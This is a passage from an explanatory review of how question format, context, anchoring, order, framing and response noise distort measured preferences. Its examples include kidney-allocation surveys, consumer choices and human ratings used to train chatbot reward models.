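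When people chose between the two programmes, 67% picked X. In a matching task, other people saw the same figures without the cost of X and filled in the cost that would make the programmes equally good. Someone who writes $40 million thinks X is not worth its actual cost of $55 million, and should therefore choose Y. By this measure, only 4% preferred X.

X saves 70 more lives than Y and costs $43 million more, or about $614,000 for each extra life saved. Two thirds of the choosers were willing to pay that, while nearly all the matchers put a lower price on a life. A government that based its value of a life on the choices would therefore fund programmes that it would reject if it used the matching answers.

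This is the prominence effect, in which the feature people consider most important, here lives, has more weight in a choice than in matching. One explanation is that people can choose by picking the option that is better on the most important feature, which is easy to defend. Matching requires an exchange rate between lives and dollars, so people have to consider both.

Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, extended the comparison to other formats. When people judged how strongly they preferred one option, the most important feature influenced them as much as it did in choices. It had less influence when they gave the monetary value of an option, as it did in matching, and its influence on ratings fell in between. Weights from a choice survey are therefore hard to treat as neutral exchange rates. If most people regard years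 of life as the main consideration in allocating kidneys, a survey that has them choose between patients will probably give those years more weight than one that asks how many extra years would offset two years of waiting.

### Side by side or one at a time

A choice differs from a rating in another way. People who choose see both options at once, whereas people who rate or price things often see them one at a time. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, isolated this difference by asking for the same kind of answer throughout. He had 112 students imagine hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY and say what salary they would pay. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written only 10 but had an average of 4.9. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations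 of Options*, give the average offers:

| | 70 programs, grade 3.0 | 10 programs, grade 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both candidates | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Students who saw only one | $26,800 | $32,700 |

The students knew what a good grade was but not whether 70 programs in an unfamiliar language was a lot, so those who saw only one candidate relied on the grade. Students who saw both could tell that one candidate had seven times the other's experience. Hsee hypothesizes that features that are hard to judge in isolation count for more when people see the options side by side.

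He tested this with two CD players, one with better sound and one that held more discs. Sound quality was given as a distortion figure that meant little to most students. Students who saw both players offered more for the one with better sound ($228 against $204), but those who saw only one player offered more if it was the one with the larger capacity ($256 against $212). When Hsee told other students the best and worst distortion figures on the market, they offered more for the player with better sound in both conditions.

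The same shift affects judgments of fairness. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White in which people judged ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, while the other gave each of them $500. When people saw both settlements together, 75% found the first more acceptable. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. People can see an unequal split as bad without a comparison, but they need to see the $500 to judge whether $600 is good. A researcher could therefore conclude that people care mainly about money or mainly about fairness, depending on whether they judged the settlements together or separately.

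In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, people chose between bets side by side but priced them one at a time, so the kind of answer and the number of bets they saw at once changed together. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear* varied the two separately. People who saw the bets separately preferred the riskier ones both when choosing and when pricing, while those who saw them together preferred the less risky ones. Part of the original preference reversal may therefore come from whether people could compare the bets, rather than from naming a price. Being able to compare options cannot explain the road safety result, because the people who did the matching task also saw both programmes.

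Whether to show options side by side or one at a time depends on the decision being studied. A hospital with one kidney has to compare patients, so a side-by-side question resembles the real decision. A chatbot user usually reads a single answer and may never notice a difference that would settle a side-by-side comparison.

### Ratings and comparisons in chatbot training

Developers who train language models on human judgments have to decide between these formats. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was an early test of whether the format matters. It used 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model of the time. One group of thirteen online workers rated the answers separately from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared the answers in each pair, with "equal" allowed. Four workers judged each item, and the team combined three of the four judgments.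 The team then turned the ratings into comparisons by checking which answer in each pair had the higher score.

The two formats disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people and 59.4% for the language model GPT-3.5, but its tables show these figures the other way round.) Most of the disagreements were not reversals:

| Result | Share of the 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% |
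| Tie in both formats | 13.3% |
| Tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

In three quarters of the disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Ties are common in ratings because people use only part of the scale. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, so two answers could easily get the same number even if a reader would prefer one of them.

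The low rate of outright reversals is only partly reassuring. Among the pairs for which both formats produced a winner, about a third had opposite winners, compared with the half expected by chance. The two formats gave the same result for 40.6% of all pairs. If the two sets of answers had been unrelated, that figure would have been about 33%, given how often each format recorded a tie or a win.

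But this does not measure how often a person contradicts themselves, because different people did the rating and the comparing. When Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth worker's comparisons against the majority of the other three, they matched only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie. Much of the 59.4% may therefore reflect disagreement between people. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 people judged each item and often split over which of two answers to an open-ended request was better. With so much disagreement, a result based on three people can easily change with three others.

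Seeing the answers together also seems to matter. Bansal's team had people rate both answers side by side, still from 1 to 7, and compared these ratings with the separate ones. The two sets of ratings disagreed on 58% of pairs, almost as often as ratings and choices did. The team suggests that people attend to different qualities when they see two answers together. In one example, people who compared the answers preferred the dense one and found the other dull, while people who rated them separately marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions.

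The format also affected which system looked better. The team trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. Human judges evaluated the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When the judges compared answers directly, the system trained on comparisons won 45.1% of the time and the one trained on ratings won 39.2%, while Alpaca without selection won 33.9%. When the judges rated answers instead, the system trained on ratings did very slightly better, gaining 5 points over Alpaca while the other gained 4.3. A developer who tests a model in the same format that produced its training data may therefore overestimate the improvement.

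Later work has not settled how large the format effect is within one person. Zhao and colleagues say that the same annotators used both formats in Bansal's data, but this contradicts Bansal's account of the recruitment. In their own study, experts in Chinese painting did use both formats, but Zhao and colleagues report how closely the experts agreed with one another in each format, not how often an expert's comparisons contradicted that expert's ratings. The advantage of comparisons tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception. Estimating the effect within individuals would also require people to answer twice in the same format, to show how much their answers change anyway.

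### Do people construct their preferences or discover them?

In *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a range of views about how much of an answer people have before they are asked. At one extreme, they have a settled answer to almost anything, and the researcher only has to ask clearly. At the other, they hold a few basic values and have to derive more specific answers from them when asked. Slovic's work on constructed preferences is close to the second view. If people build an answer from whatever the task makes prominent, a different task will lead to a different answer.

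In *Rational Individual Behaviour in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), Plott instead proposed that people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to discover them. He called this the discovered preference hypothesis. People's first answers in an unfamiliar task are impulsive. With experience, people become more consistent, and eventually they also take into account how others will behave. On this view, reversals occur because people are new to the task.

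The constructed view better explains the direction of the errors. Before their first experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted which bet people would choose and which they would price higher. People who were merely confused would make mistakes in both directions. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) allowed for variation in people's answers from one occasion to the next and still found reversals. People's choices were quite regular, and so were their valuations, but the two tasks seemed to involve different mental processes. Plott's hypothesis does not explain why inexperience should produce this pattern.

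Plott's hypothesis does better at explaining the effects of practice. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) had people price bets in repeated auctions, seeing the results of each round before bidding again. The usual reversals appeared at first, but by the fifth round bids mostly agreed with choices, and the remaining reversals no longer favoured one direction. Collins and James (2015) contrast this result with the variations Grether and Plott tried, which did not eliminate the effect. The difference fits Plott's view that money alone is not enough and that people also need to experience the consequences of their answers. The auction results are also compatible with constructed preferences, since the auctions may have taught people a new way to construct a price, but that explanation would fit almost any result. The constructed view makes firm predictions only when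 it includes a specific mechanism, such as compatibility or prominence.

Consistent answers after practice also do not prove that people have discovered preferences they already had. In *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* (2003), Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found that people in repeated auctions moved their bids towards the prices they had seen in earlier rounds. If bidders copy the market, their bids will become steadier without their learning anything about their own preferences. A fairer test would give separate groups long practice in different formats. If people discover existing preferences, the groups should end up ranking the options the same way.

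Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews with the students who had played for money can be read both ways. The experimenter explained the inconsistency to 11 of them and, if they would not change their answers, described how someone could exploit it. Suppose a student values the long shot at 500 points and the safe bet at 350, but would rather play the safe bet. The experimenter sells the student the long shot for 500, swaps it for the safe bet and buys that back for 350. The student has lost 150 points without playing either bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about this scheme, and two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt. The nine who changed may have recognised a mistake or given in to an experimenter who was pressing them increasingly hard.

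Hsee's CD player study suggests that both views can be right about different parts of the same answer. Students apparently cared about sound quality, since it affected what they would pay as soon as they understood the figures, but until then they had no way to judge the number they were given. They may still have made up the exact price on the spot.

Even if Plott's hypothesis is correct, it gives only limited reason to trust surveys about public values. Someone who bids too much in an auction finds out when they have to pay, but a respondent who gives a kidney to patient A in a survey gets no feedback that could reveal a mistake, and will probably answer such questions only once. Fischhoff thought people were most likely to have settled values when they had personal experience of an issue and had met the question in a familiar form, which is rarely the case in a survey on allocating kidneys.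 Researchers can help respondents work out a view before answering, but Fischhoff also saw a danger that this help may suggest a view they would not have reached by themselves.

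## How do order, starting numbers and the other options on offer bias a choice?

Even when the question format stays the same, people's answers can change with the other options shown, a number mentioned earlier, the order of the items and the wording of the outcomes. Standard choice models have no term for these influences, so an analyst who fits such a model will mistake them for part of people's values.

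### A third option changes the choice between two others

Suppose a shop sells one beer at $1.80 a six-pack with a quality rating of 50 out of 100, and another at $2.60 with a rating of 70. It then adds a third at $1.80 with a rating of 40. Nobody has a reason to buy the third beer, because the first costs the same and is better, but adding it can make the first beer more popular. Psychologists call the third beer a decoy and the result the attraction effect.

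Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, had 153 business students choose among products such as beers, cars and television sets, with and without a decoy that was worse than one of the other options. Students picked the decoy only about 2% of the time, but adding it raised the better option's share by 9.2 percentage points on average. One car's share against its rival rose from 44% to 66%.

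Under independence from irrelevant alternatives, the condition behind Luce's rule, a third car can take buyers from the first two but can't change the ratio of their shares. Here that ratio rose from about 0.8 to about 1.9. The result also violates a weaker condition called regularity, which holds that adding an option can't make an existing one more likely to be chosen. An analyst can drop independence by letting similar options share some of their random error. Regularity is harder to drop because it holds in every model that gives each option a fixed score plus a random error.

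The added option does not have to be worse than the others. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, showed 372 students sets of products in which one option lay between two extremes. Options gained 17.5 percentage points on average when they were in the middle, which is known as the compromise effect. In one case, students chose between two calculator batteries after also seeing a third that was out of stock:

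| Out-of-stock battery on display | Chose 12 hours, 2% risk of corrosion | Chose 14 hours, 4% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours, no risk | 66% | 34% |
| 16 hours, 6% risk | 40% | 60% |

The majority preference reversed because of a battery that nobody could have.

Simonson proposed that people who are unsure which feature matters more look for a choice they can justify, either because it is clearly better than another option or because it is a compromise. To test this, he told some students that their classmates would evaluate their choices and might ask them to defend those choices. The attraction effect was about 17 points larger in this group, but the compromise effect hardly changed, so the experiment supports his explanation only for the attraction effect. Huber and colleagues had considered a perceptual explanation, in which a decoy rated 40 widens the range of quality and makes the difference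 between 50 and 70 look smaller. However, widening the range further did not strengthen the attraction effect, so perception can't fully explain it.

Two teams reported that the attraction effect often fails to appear. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies with more natural options, including fruit, photographed hotel rooms and drinks that people tasted, and none produced the effect. In one, adding a diluted grape drink reduced the share choosing the normal grape drink from 53% to 39%. The team then offered people two gambles and varied only how the chances of winning appeared. When the chances were numbers, a decoy raised the share choosing the riskier gamble from 14% to 28%. When the chances were shaded areas on a wheel, the decoy raised it from 24% to 26%. Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the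 Attraction Effect*, tried to produce the effect 91 times and found a reliable effect in 11 of them.

Defenders replied that the effect occurs only under certain conditions. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* attributes failures to find it in visual tasks to decoys that were not consistently worse than the target. In the largest recent test, *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) fixed their analysis in advance and recruited 2,293 people. They tested 24 display conditions, half with bar graphs instead of numbers, and found the effect in 23. It was weaker with graphs and when the competing option sat between the target and the decoy, which makes the target and decoy harder to compare. The graph results contradict the claim that only numerals produce the effect, but not the results with fruit and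 drinks, because bar graphs still show exact quantities.

In *Where are the context effects?*, Cai and Pleskac combined 29,538 observations from 23 papers. Adding an option reliably changed the ratio between the original two options' shares, which is strong evidence against independence, the assumption that this ratio stays fixed. The attraction and compromise effects raised an option's absolute share only weakly, so there is much weaker evidence against regularity, the assumption that adding an option never raises another option's share.

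Consumer researchers worry that these effects depend on artificial tables of numbers. A kidney survey is such a table, so this worry gives little reason to discount the effects in research on values. Pairwise comparison keeps decoys out of any single question, which is an advantage over asking people to rank four patients, but a survey usually asks many questions in a row. *Context effects in consumer decision-making* (Lang, 2026) reviews 460 tests of 15 such effects, including one in which the trade-offs people met in earlier choices influence later ones. Someone who has just seen several patients gain a year of life for each year they waited may judge the next pair by that rate.

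### Arbitrary starting numbers

Anchoring, which Lichtenstein and Slovic used to explain why people overprice long shots, also occurs with numbers unrelated to the option. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wines, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. Students with digits in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

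The students' prices were nevertheless orderly. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better-rated wine above the other. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices, not a single one. If someone's range for an ordinary wine is $5 to $30, they might say yes or no when asked whether they would pay $25. But once they say yes, they have to value the better wine at more than $25 to be consistent.

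Starting numbers affect the prices people set even for something they have already experienced, so unfamiliarity does not explain the effect. In a second experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant sound and then named the payment they would need to hear it again for various lengths of time. Before naming a payment, some were asked whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, others were asked about 50 cents, and the rest were given no starting number. On average, the 10-cent group wanted 40 cents, the 50-cent group wanted 60, and the group with no starting number wanted 44.

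Although inconsistent answers are evidence that something is wrong, consistent answers are only weak evidence that they reflect values the person already held. Ariely and colleagues point out that people who remember their earlier choices and accept transitivity will never violate it, however arbitrary the first choice was. A respondent might, on a whim, favour the patient who has waited longer in the first kidney question, then apply that rule to the next 59. The answers would fit a choice model almost perfectly. If a different opening pair had led the same person to favour years of life, those answers could have fitted just as well, with different weights. A better test is to start different groups from different points and see whether they arrive at the same weights.

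Later research suggests that the effect on prices is real but usually smaller. Maniadis, in *Anchoring in economics*, reports a meta-analysis of 53 studies that found a moderate effect, below the early estimates. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, note that anchoring replicates well in its classic tasks but inconsistently when people say what they would pay. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a broader meta-analysis, found a large effect overall, but little or none when the starting number was random, as social security digits are. It also found weaker anchoring when people had monetary incentives, while Maniadis found no clear difference.

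Starting numbers that seem informative are therefore the greater danger in a survey. A question such as "Would you pay $50 a year for this scheme?" may suggest that $50 is a normal amount. Removing numbers from the answer may help. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports that anchoring disappeared in two studies that used a visual scale or a choice between two options. This evidence is limited, but it gives some reason to ask people to compare options rather than price them.

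### Position and order

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had people rate pairs of chatbot answers, presented one after the other, on a slider from 1 to 100 that hid the number to avoid anchoring. The second answer scored about 2.6 points higher, whether people read the answers or listened to them, probably because it was fresher in memory. This effect is small. When people declared a winner, their two ratings differed by an average of 28 points for audio and 42 for text, so position would mainly decide close cases. Other studies have found an advantage for whatever comes first, so researchers can't just subtract a standard correction.

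The order of whole questions can also affect answers, because people use one case to judge the next. For example, in one case a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a person off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Many people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the person. People who see the footbridge case first tend to judge the two more alike, perhaps because they find it harder to excuse one killing after condemning another.

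Order also affects experts, so unfamiliarity with the cases can't fully explain the effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested 324 professional philosophers and more than 2,000 other people on several pairs of moral dilemmas. Order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, such as whether using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. So to some extent, they fitted their principles to their recent verdicts rather than just applying settled principles to each case.

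In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), the same two researchers made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the scenario. This did not reduce the effects of order, which were also no smaller among philosophers who said they specialised in the issue or already had a stable opinion about it. These results are evidence against the idea that careful thought alone will give a survey stable answers, although a short delay during a questionnaire is a weak substitute for discussion with other people.

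### Gains and losses

Describing the same outcome in two ways can lead people to make different choices, an effect psychologists call framing. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the sure programme. A second group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the sure programme.

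Tversky and Kahneman explain this by the starting point people adopt. "Saved" leads people to compare the outcomes with everyone dying, so the outcomes look like gains, and people tend to play safe with gains. "Die" leads them to compare the outcomes with everyone living, so the outcomes look like losses, and people will gamble to avoid a loss. The values a model infers then depend on which starting point the wording suggested. An agency that used the first version would conclude that the public dislikes risking lives, and one that used the second would conclude the opposite.

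The effect replicates well. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an effect roughly half the original size. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found the effect in the philosophers they tested.

Researchers dispute whether the framing effect shows a bias at all. Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, argues that many people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 will die" as "at least 400". On those readings, the two sure programmes differ, and the choices make sense. When Mandel wrote "exactly 200", the effect disappeared. But Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) made the wording unambiguous in another way and still found the effect. Either answer is a problem for a survey. If Mandel is right, respondents were consistent but answered a different question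 from the one the researcher intended, and a choice model can't reveal that.

### When the quantity hardly matters

In a survey at shopping malls in Atlanta, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1993) asked people what they would pay to cover waste-oil ponds with nets to keep migrating birds from dying in them. They told one group that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, a pattern economists call scope insensitivity.

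One explanation is that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and put a price on their feeling about it, and that feeling does not depend on the number of birds. Another is that they name a suitable donation to a good cause. Either way, the answer may be sincere, but it expresses an attitude rather than how much they value saving a particular number of birds.

Defenders of these surveys blame the design of the questionnaire, which also described the numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. Respondents who paid attention to these shares would have seen little difference between the three versions. A panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow advised the US government in 1993 that surveys used to assess environmental damage should show adequate sensitivity to scope. Richard Carson's *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of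 Insensitivity to Scope* (1997) reviewed the evidence and found that most studies with separate groups detected higher payments for larger amounts. He attributed many of the failures to vague descriptions, implausible schemes and hasty interviews.

Critics answer that detecting a difference is too easy a test, because with enough respondents a rise from $80 to $88 would pass. But nobody expects people to pay 100 times as much for 100 times as many birds, since each extra bird may matter less and household budgets are limited. Desvousges, Mathews and Train therefore used a stricter test that does not require guessing how fast the value should rise. What people would pay for one improvement, plus what they would pay for a second once they had the first, should equal what they would pay for both together. In 2015 they applied this test to a survey about rivers and lakes whose original version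 had passed the ordinary test, and the parts added up to far more than the whole. Good design thus seems to remove the most extreme insensitivity, but not to make the amounts reliable enough to add up, as a damage assessment requires.

### What randomising the display can fix

Researchers often deal with these effects by randomising the display, which works well for position. Suppose A's score is 1 higher than B's, so that A would win 73% of the time without a position effect, and that being shown second adds 0.5 to an option's score. A then wins 82% of the time when it comes second and 62% when it comes first. The average over both orders is 72%, slightly too low because averaging pulls results towards 50%. If position added 2, the average would be only 61%, and the estimated gap would be less than half its true size. Recording the position and giving it its own weight in the model avoids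 this. Neither method corrects individual answers, so someone who answers only a few questions may still get a misleading set of weights.

Decoys can cancel out in the same way. In Simonson's study, the cheaper of two beers had a 31% share when there was no decoy, 43% when the decoy favoured it and 19% when the decoy favoured its rival. The last two shares average 31%, the same as with no decoy. The compromise effect is harder to cancel. If a survey draws sets of three patients at random, a patient with middling figures will be in the middle more often than one with extreme figures, and so will benefit from the effect across the whole survey.

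Randomising question order prevents one sequence from affecting everyone, but it does not recover what people would have said about each case alone. If seeing the footbridge case first makes people judge diverting the trolley more harshly, the half of the sample that sees it first will still give harsher answers. Only each person's first answer is free of this influence.

When a question includes a starting number, the average answer depends on the number the researcher picked. In the experiment with the unpleasant sound, the groups that started from 10 and 50 cents averaged about 50 cents combined, compared with 44 cents for people given no starting number. A higher pair of starting numbers would probably have raised the average, so it is better to leave starting numbers out.

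For framing, there may be no undistorted answer to recover. Pooling Tversky and Kahneman's two groups gives 47% for the sure programme, which suggests a divided public, although the two wordings produced large, opposite majorities. Randomly assigning respondents to different wordings is still worthwhile because it shows how much the result depends on the wording, which a survey with a single version would not reveal.

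Averaging answers across different versions of the question does not reduce scope insensitivity, because it affects every version. An agency that divided the payments by the number of birds would get 4 cents per bird from the group told about 2,000 birds and less than 0.05 cents per bird from the group told about 200,000.

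## How consistent are people from one comparison to the next?

People sometimes answer the same question differently the second time. Researchers can measure this by repeating a pair of options. They can also look for contradictions between pairs, such as someone choosing A over B and B over C, but C over A.

### The same two patients again

In their kidney study, Boerstler and colleagues showed people 60 pairs of patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. To make these six harder to recognise, the team randomised which side each patient appeared on and changed the order of the features. They ran the study twice, with different features, and analysed everyone who gave at least 300 answers: 19 people the first time and 52 the second.

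The team measured response stability, the share of times a person gives their most frequent answer when the same question is repeated. Someone who picks patient A in 8 of 10 repetitions has a stability of 80%. The lowest possible value is 50%, but someone who answered by tossing a coin would average about 59% over 20 repetitions, because one side usually comes up more often by luck.

In the second study, three of the repeated pairs were easy, with one patient better on every feature that differed or on all but one. Stability was at least 99% for these pairs and 86% to 88% for the three pairs designed to divide people. According to the paper's abstract, people changed 10% to 18% of their answers to controversial pairs, but its tables show 10% to 14% for the four pairs across both studies that actually divided people. On the divisive pairs, some people were perfectly stable and others were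 at 50%. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed an answer to any repeated pair.

These figures help explain the near-even split over patients A and B, where 53% of answers favoured A. If each person had chosen A with a probability of 53% every time, stability for this pair would have been about 59%. It was 86%, so the split came mostly from people who consistently favoured one patient or the other.

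Haste does not seem to explain the changes. For each of the three divisive pairs, answers that went against a person's usual choice took longer, with a median of 8 seconds versus 6 for the rest. Misclicks can't explain much either, because a pop-up window asked people to confirm every choice and they went back less than 2% of the time. The number of differing features also explained little. One of the easy pairs differed on all five features, as the divisive pairs did, and its stability was still 99%.

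The gap between a person's scores for the two patients mattered more. The team calculated these scores from estimates of each person's feature weights. On the divisive pairs, people whose scores were closer together gave less stable answers (a correlation of 0.43), as choice models predict. But the test was partly circular because the team estimated the weights using answers that included those to the repeated pairs, so anyone who wavered over a pair would tend to end up with close scores for it.

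Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, avoided this problem by estimating the weights only from pairs that were not repeated, and found the same relationship. Their study was also much larger, with 404 people who each completed three to five sessions and compared kidney patients on eight features. On average, people changed between 6% and 20% of their answers, depending on the pair. They were most stable when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and much less stable when two or four features favoured each patient.

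As Boerstler and colleagues point out, people waver on close cases, which reveal the most about where they draw the line. This makes it harder to learn how much weight they give each feature. If one patient is better in nearly every way, the choice reveals little about how a person trades one feature off against another.

### Noise or a change of mind?

Someone who switches from A to B may have been distracted, or may have come to see the question differently. Averaging all their answers makes sense if they were distracted, but if they changed their mind, the later answers should probably count for more.

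Keswani and colleagues tried to tell these apart by fitting a separate model to each person's answers in each session. They then checked how often the models from two sessions made the same predictions, beyond what chance would produce, and called this model stability. A person with fixed weights who wavers over close calls should have unstable answers but a stable model. If the weights themselves shift, the model should be unstable too. The team divided people at the median of each measure:

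| | Stable model | Unstable model |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unstable answers | 55 people | 153 people |

For the 55 people with unstable answers but stable models, the changes in their answers fit the description of noise. In every session, they considered many features and weighted them in much the same way. People with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Among the 153 people in the bottom right of the table, the estimated weights changed a lot from one session to the next.

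Those movements are hard to interpret because a model fitted to 60 answers is imprecise. Boerstler's team had measured this imprecision with their artificial respondent, which always followed the same rule. Models fitted to different sessions of its answers agreed on only 89% of pairs, compared with 80% for a real person's sessions. So roughly half of the disagreement between a person's sessions might have appeared even if the person had been perfectly consistent.

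The same caution applies to the comparison between different people. Their models agreed on 73% of pairs, only slightly less than single-session models of the same person. This probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the models of different people used answers from all of their sessions and were therefore more precise.

Better evidence for real change comes from testing whether a model's predictions get worse over time. If people's answers vary randomly around fixed weights, a model trained on one session should be equally accurate for every later session. In three of four tests, Keswani and colleagues found that errors increased with the number of questions since training for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures. Something about these people's answers was changing, but growing carelessness, perhaps from fatigue, could produce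 the same result.

Keswani and colleagues accept that choices alone can't show why some people gradually drop features. If they are saving effort, their early answers are the better guide, but if they have worked out what they care about most, their later answers are. The researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons. They also found that when they trained a model on each person's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both.

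Judgments of chatbot answers may be less stable still. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of the participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons and preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68%). They did so 74% of the time when they had originally called one answer "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

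These percentages are rough because so few people took part. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%. The scale also allowed people to answer "about the same", so some of the mismatches may be ties instead of reversals. The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on the "much better" judgments. This makes the test data more reliable but leaves out the close cases, so a good result is little evidence of how well the model handles them.

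### Correcting for swapped answers

If wavering is random, researchers can estimate how much it distorts their results and correct for it. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) developed a method for doing this in conjoint experiments, described in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*. Conjoint experiments are surveys that show people profiles with randomly varied features, usually in pairs, to measure how much each feature matters. The kidney studies have much the same design.

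The team repeated eight published experiments with 3,289 people in the United States, on subjects such as political candidates, immigrants and housing developments. After five comparisons, each person saw the first one again with the left and right profiles swapped. People chose the same profile 77% of the time on average, with a range of 73% to 81% across experiments. None of the 9,472 people in the team's surveys reported noticing a repeated question.

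Clayton's figures are lower than the 86% to 88% stability in Boerstler's kidney study, but the two studies measured consistency differently. Boerstler's compared each answer with the person's usual one, while Clayton's compared two single answers, either of which could be the unusual one. In Boerstler's data, two answers by the same person to a divisive pair would match about 80% of the time, close to Clayton's figures.

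In a separate survey about candidates, Clayton's team repeated the questions after about a week instead of a few minutes, and answers to the conjoint comparisons still matched 79.5% of the time. Most of the inconsistency therefore seems to be there from the start instead of building up over days as people change their minds. Answers to ordinary survey questions about party and policy views were more consistent, matching 87% to 97% of the time.

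The correction assumes that each person has a true preference between the two profiles, and that each answer has a probability t of being swapped for the opposite one. Two answers match if both are right or both are swapped:

agreement = (1 − t)² + t² = 1 − 2t(1 − t).

If 75% of repeated answers match, then t(1 − t) = 0.125, which gives

t = (1 − √0.5) / 2 ≈ 0.146.

Since 25% of answer pairs fail to match, about 15% of individual answers are wrong. The second figure is lower because one wrong answer is enough to cause a mismatch.

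Now suppose that a share p of people truly prefer A. The share who choose A in the survey consists of those who prefer A and answer correctly, plus those who prefer B and have their answers swapped:

observed share = p(1 − t) + (1 − p)t = t + p(1 − 2t).

Solving for p gives

p = (observed share − t) / (1 − 2t).

With t = 0.146, an observed share of 60% becomes 0.454 / 0.708, or about 64%. Swapping pulls results towards 50% because more answers are swapped out of the larger group than into it. It also shrinks the difference between any two shares by the factor 1 − 2t, so if a feature appears to raise a candidate's support by 10 points, the true effect is about 14 points.

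The correction matters most when researchers compare groups that differ in consistency. Suppose a feature appears to raise support by 10 points in a group whose repeated answers match 90% of the time, and by 9 points in a group whose answers match 70% of the time. The corrected effects are about 11 and 14 points, so the feature matters more to the second group even though its uncorrected effect is smaller. In the eight experiments, about 82% of the differences between groups grew after correction, 12% shrank and 5% reversed. In one original study, for example, Republicans appeared more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who worked as house cleaners, but after correction Democrats appeared more opposed. Clayton and colleagues often found lower consistency among younger, male and non-white respondents. Without a correction, surveys will tend to understate how much the features matter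 to these groups.

Researchers who did not repeat a question can still estimate t from pairs of comparisons answered by the same person. The fewer features that changed between the two comparisons, the more often the answers match. Extending this trend to zero changes gives an estimate for identical comparisons. In all eight experiments, this estimate was close to the figure obtained by repeating questions.

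### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the two answers are independent, given the person's preference. It will underestimate t if people remember their first answer and repeat it, or if they make the same mistake twice. Someone who misreads a feature, or is pushed towards one option by the wording, may give the same answer every time, and the correction will not remove that error.

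Swaps must also be unrelated to what people prefer. If only one candidate's supporters are embarrassed to admit their preference, the errors run mostly in one direction, and the formula will not recover the true shares.

The evidence is mixed on whether one value of t fits every pair. Clayton's team tested 48 combinations of news sources and headlines in two separate samples and found no reliable sign that people were more consistent on some than on others. The kidney studies, however, found large differences between pairs. In Boerstler's second study, people went against their usual choice about 7% of the time on average across the six repeated pairs, but no more than 1% of the time on the easy ones. In one easy pair, 99.2% of answers favoured the same patient, and correcting that figure with t = 0.07 gives an impossible 107%.

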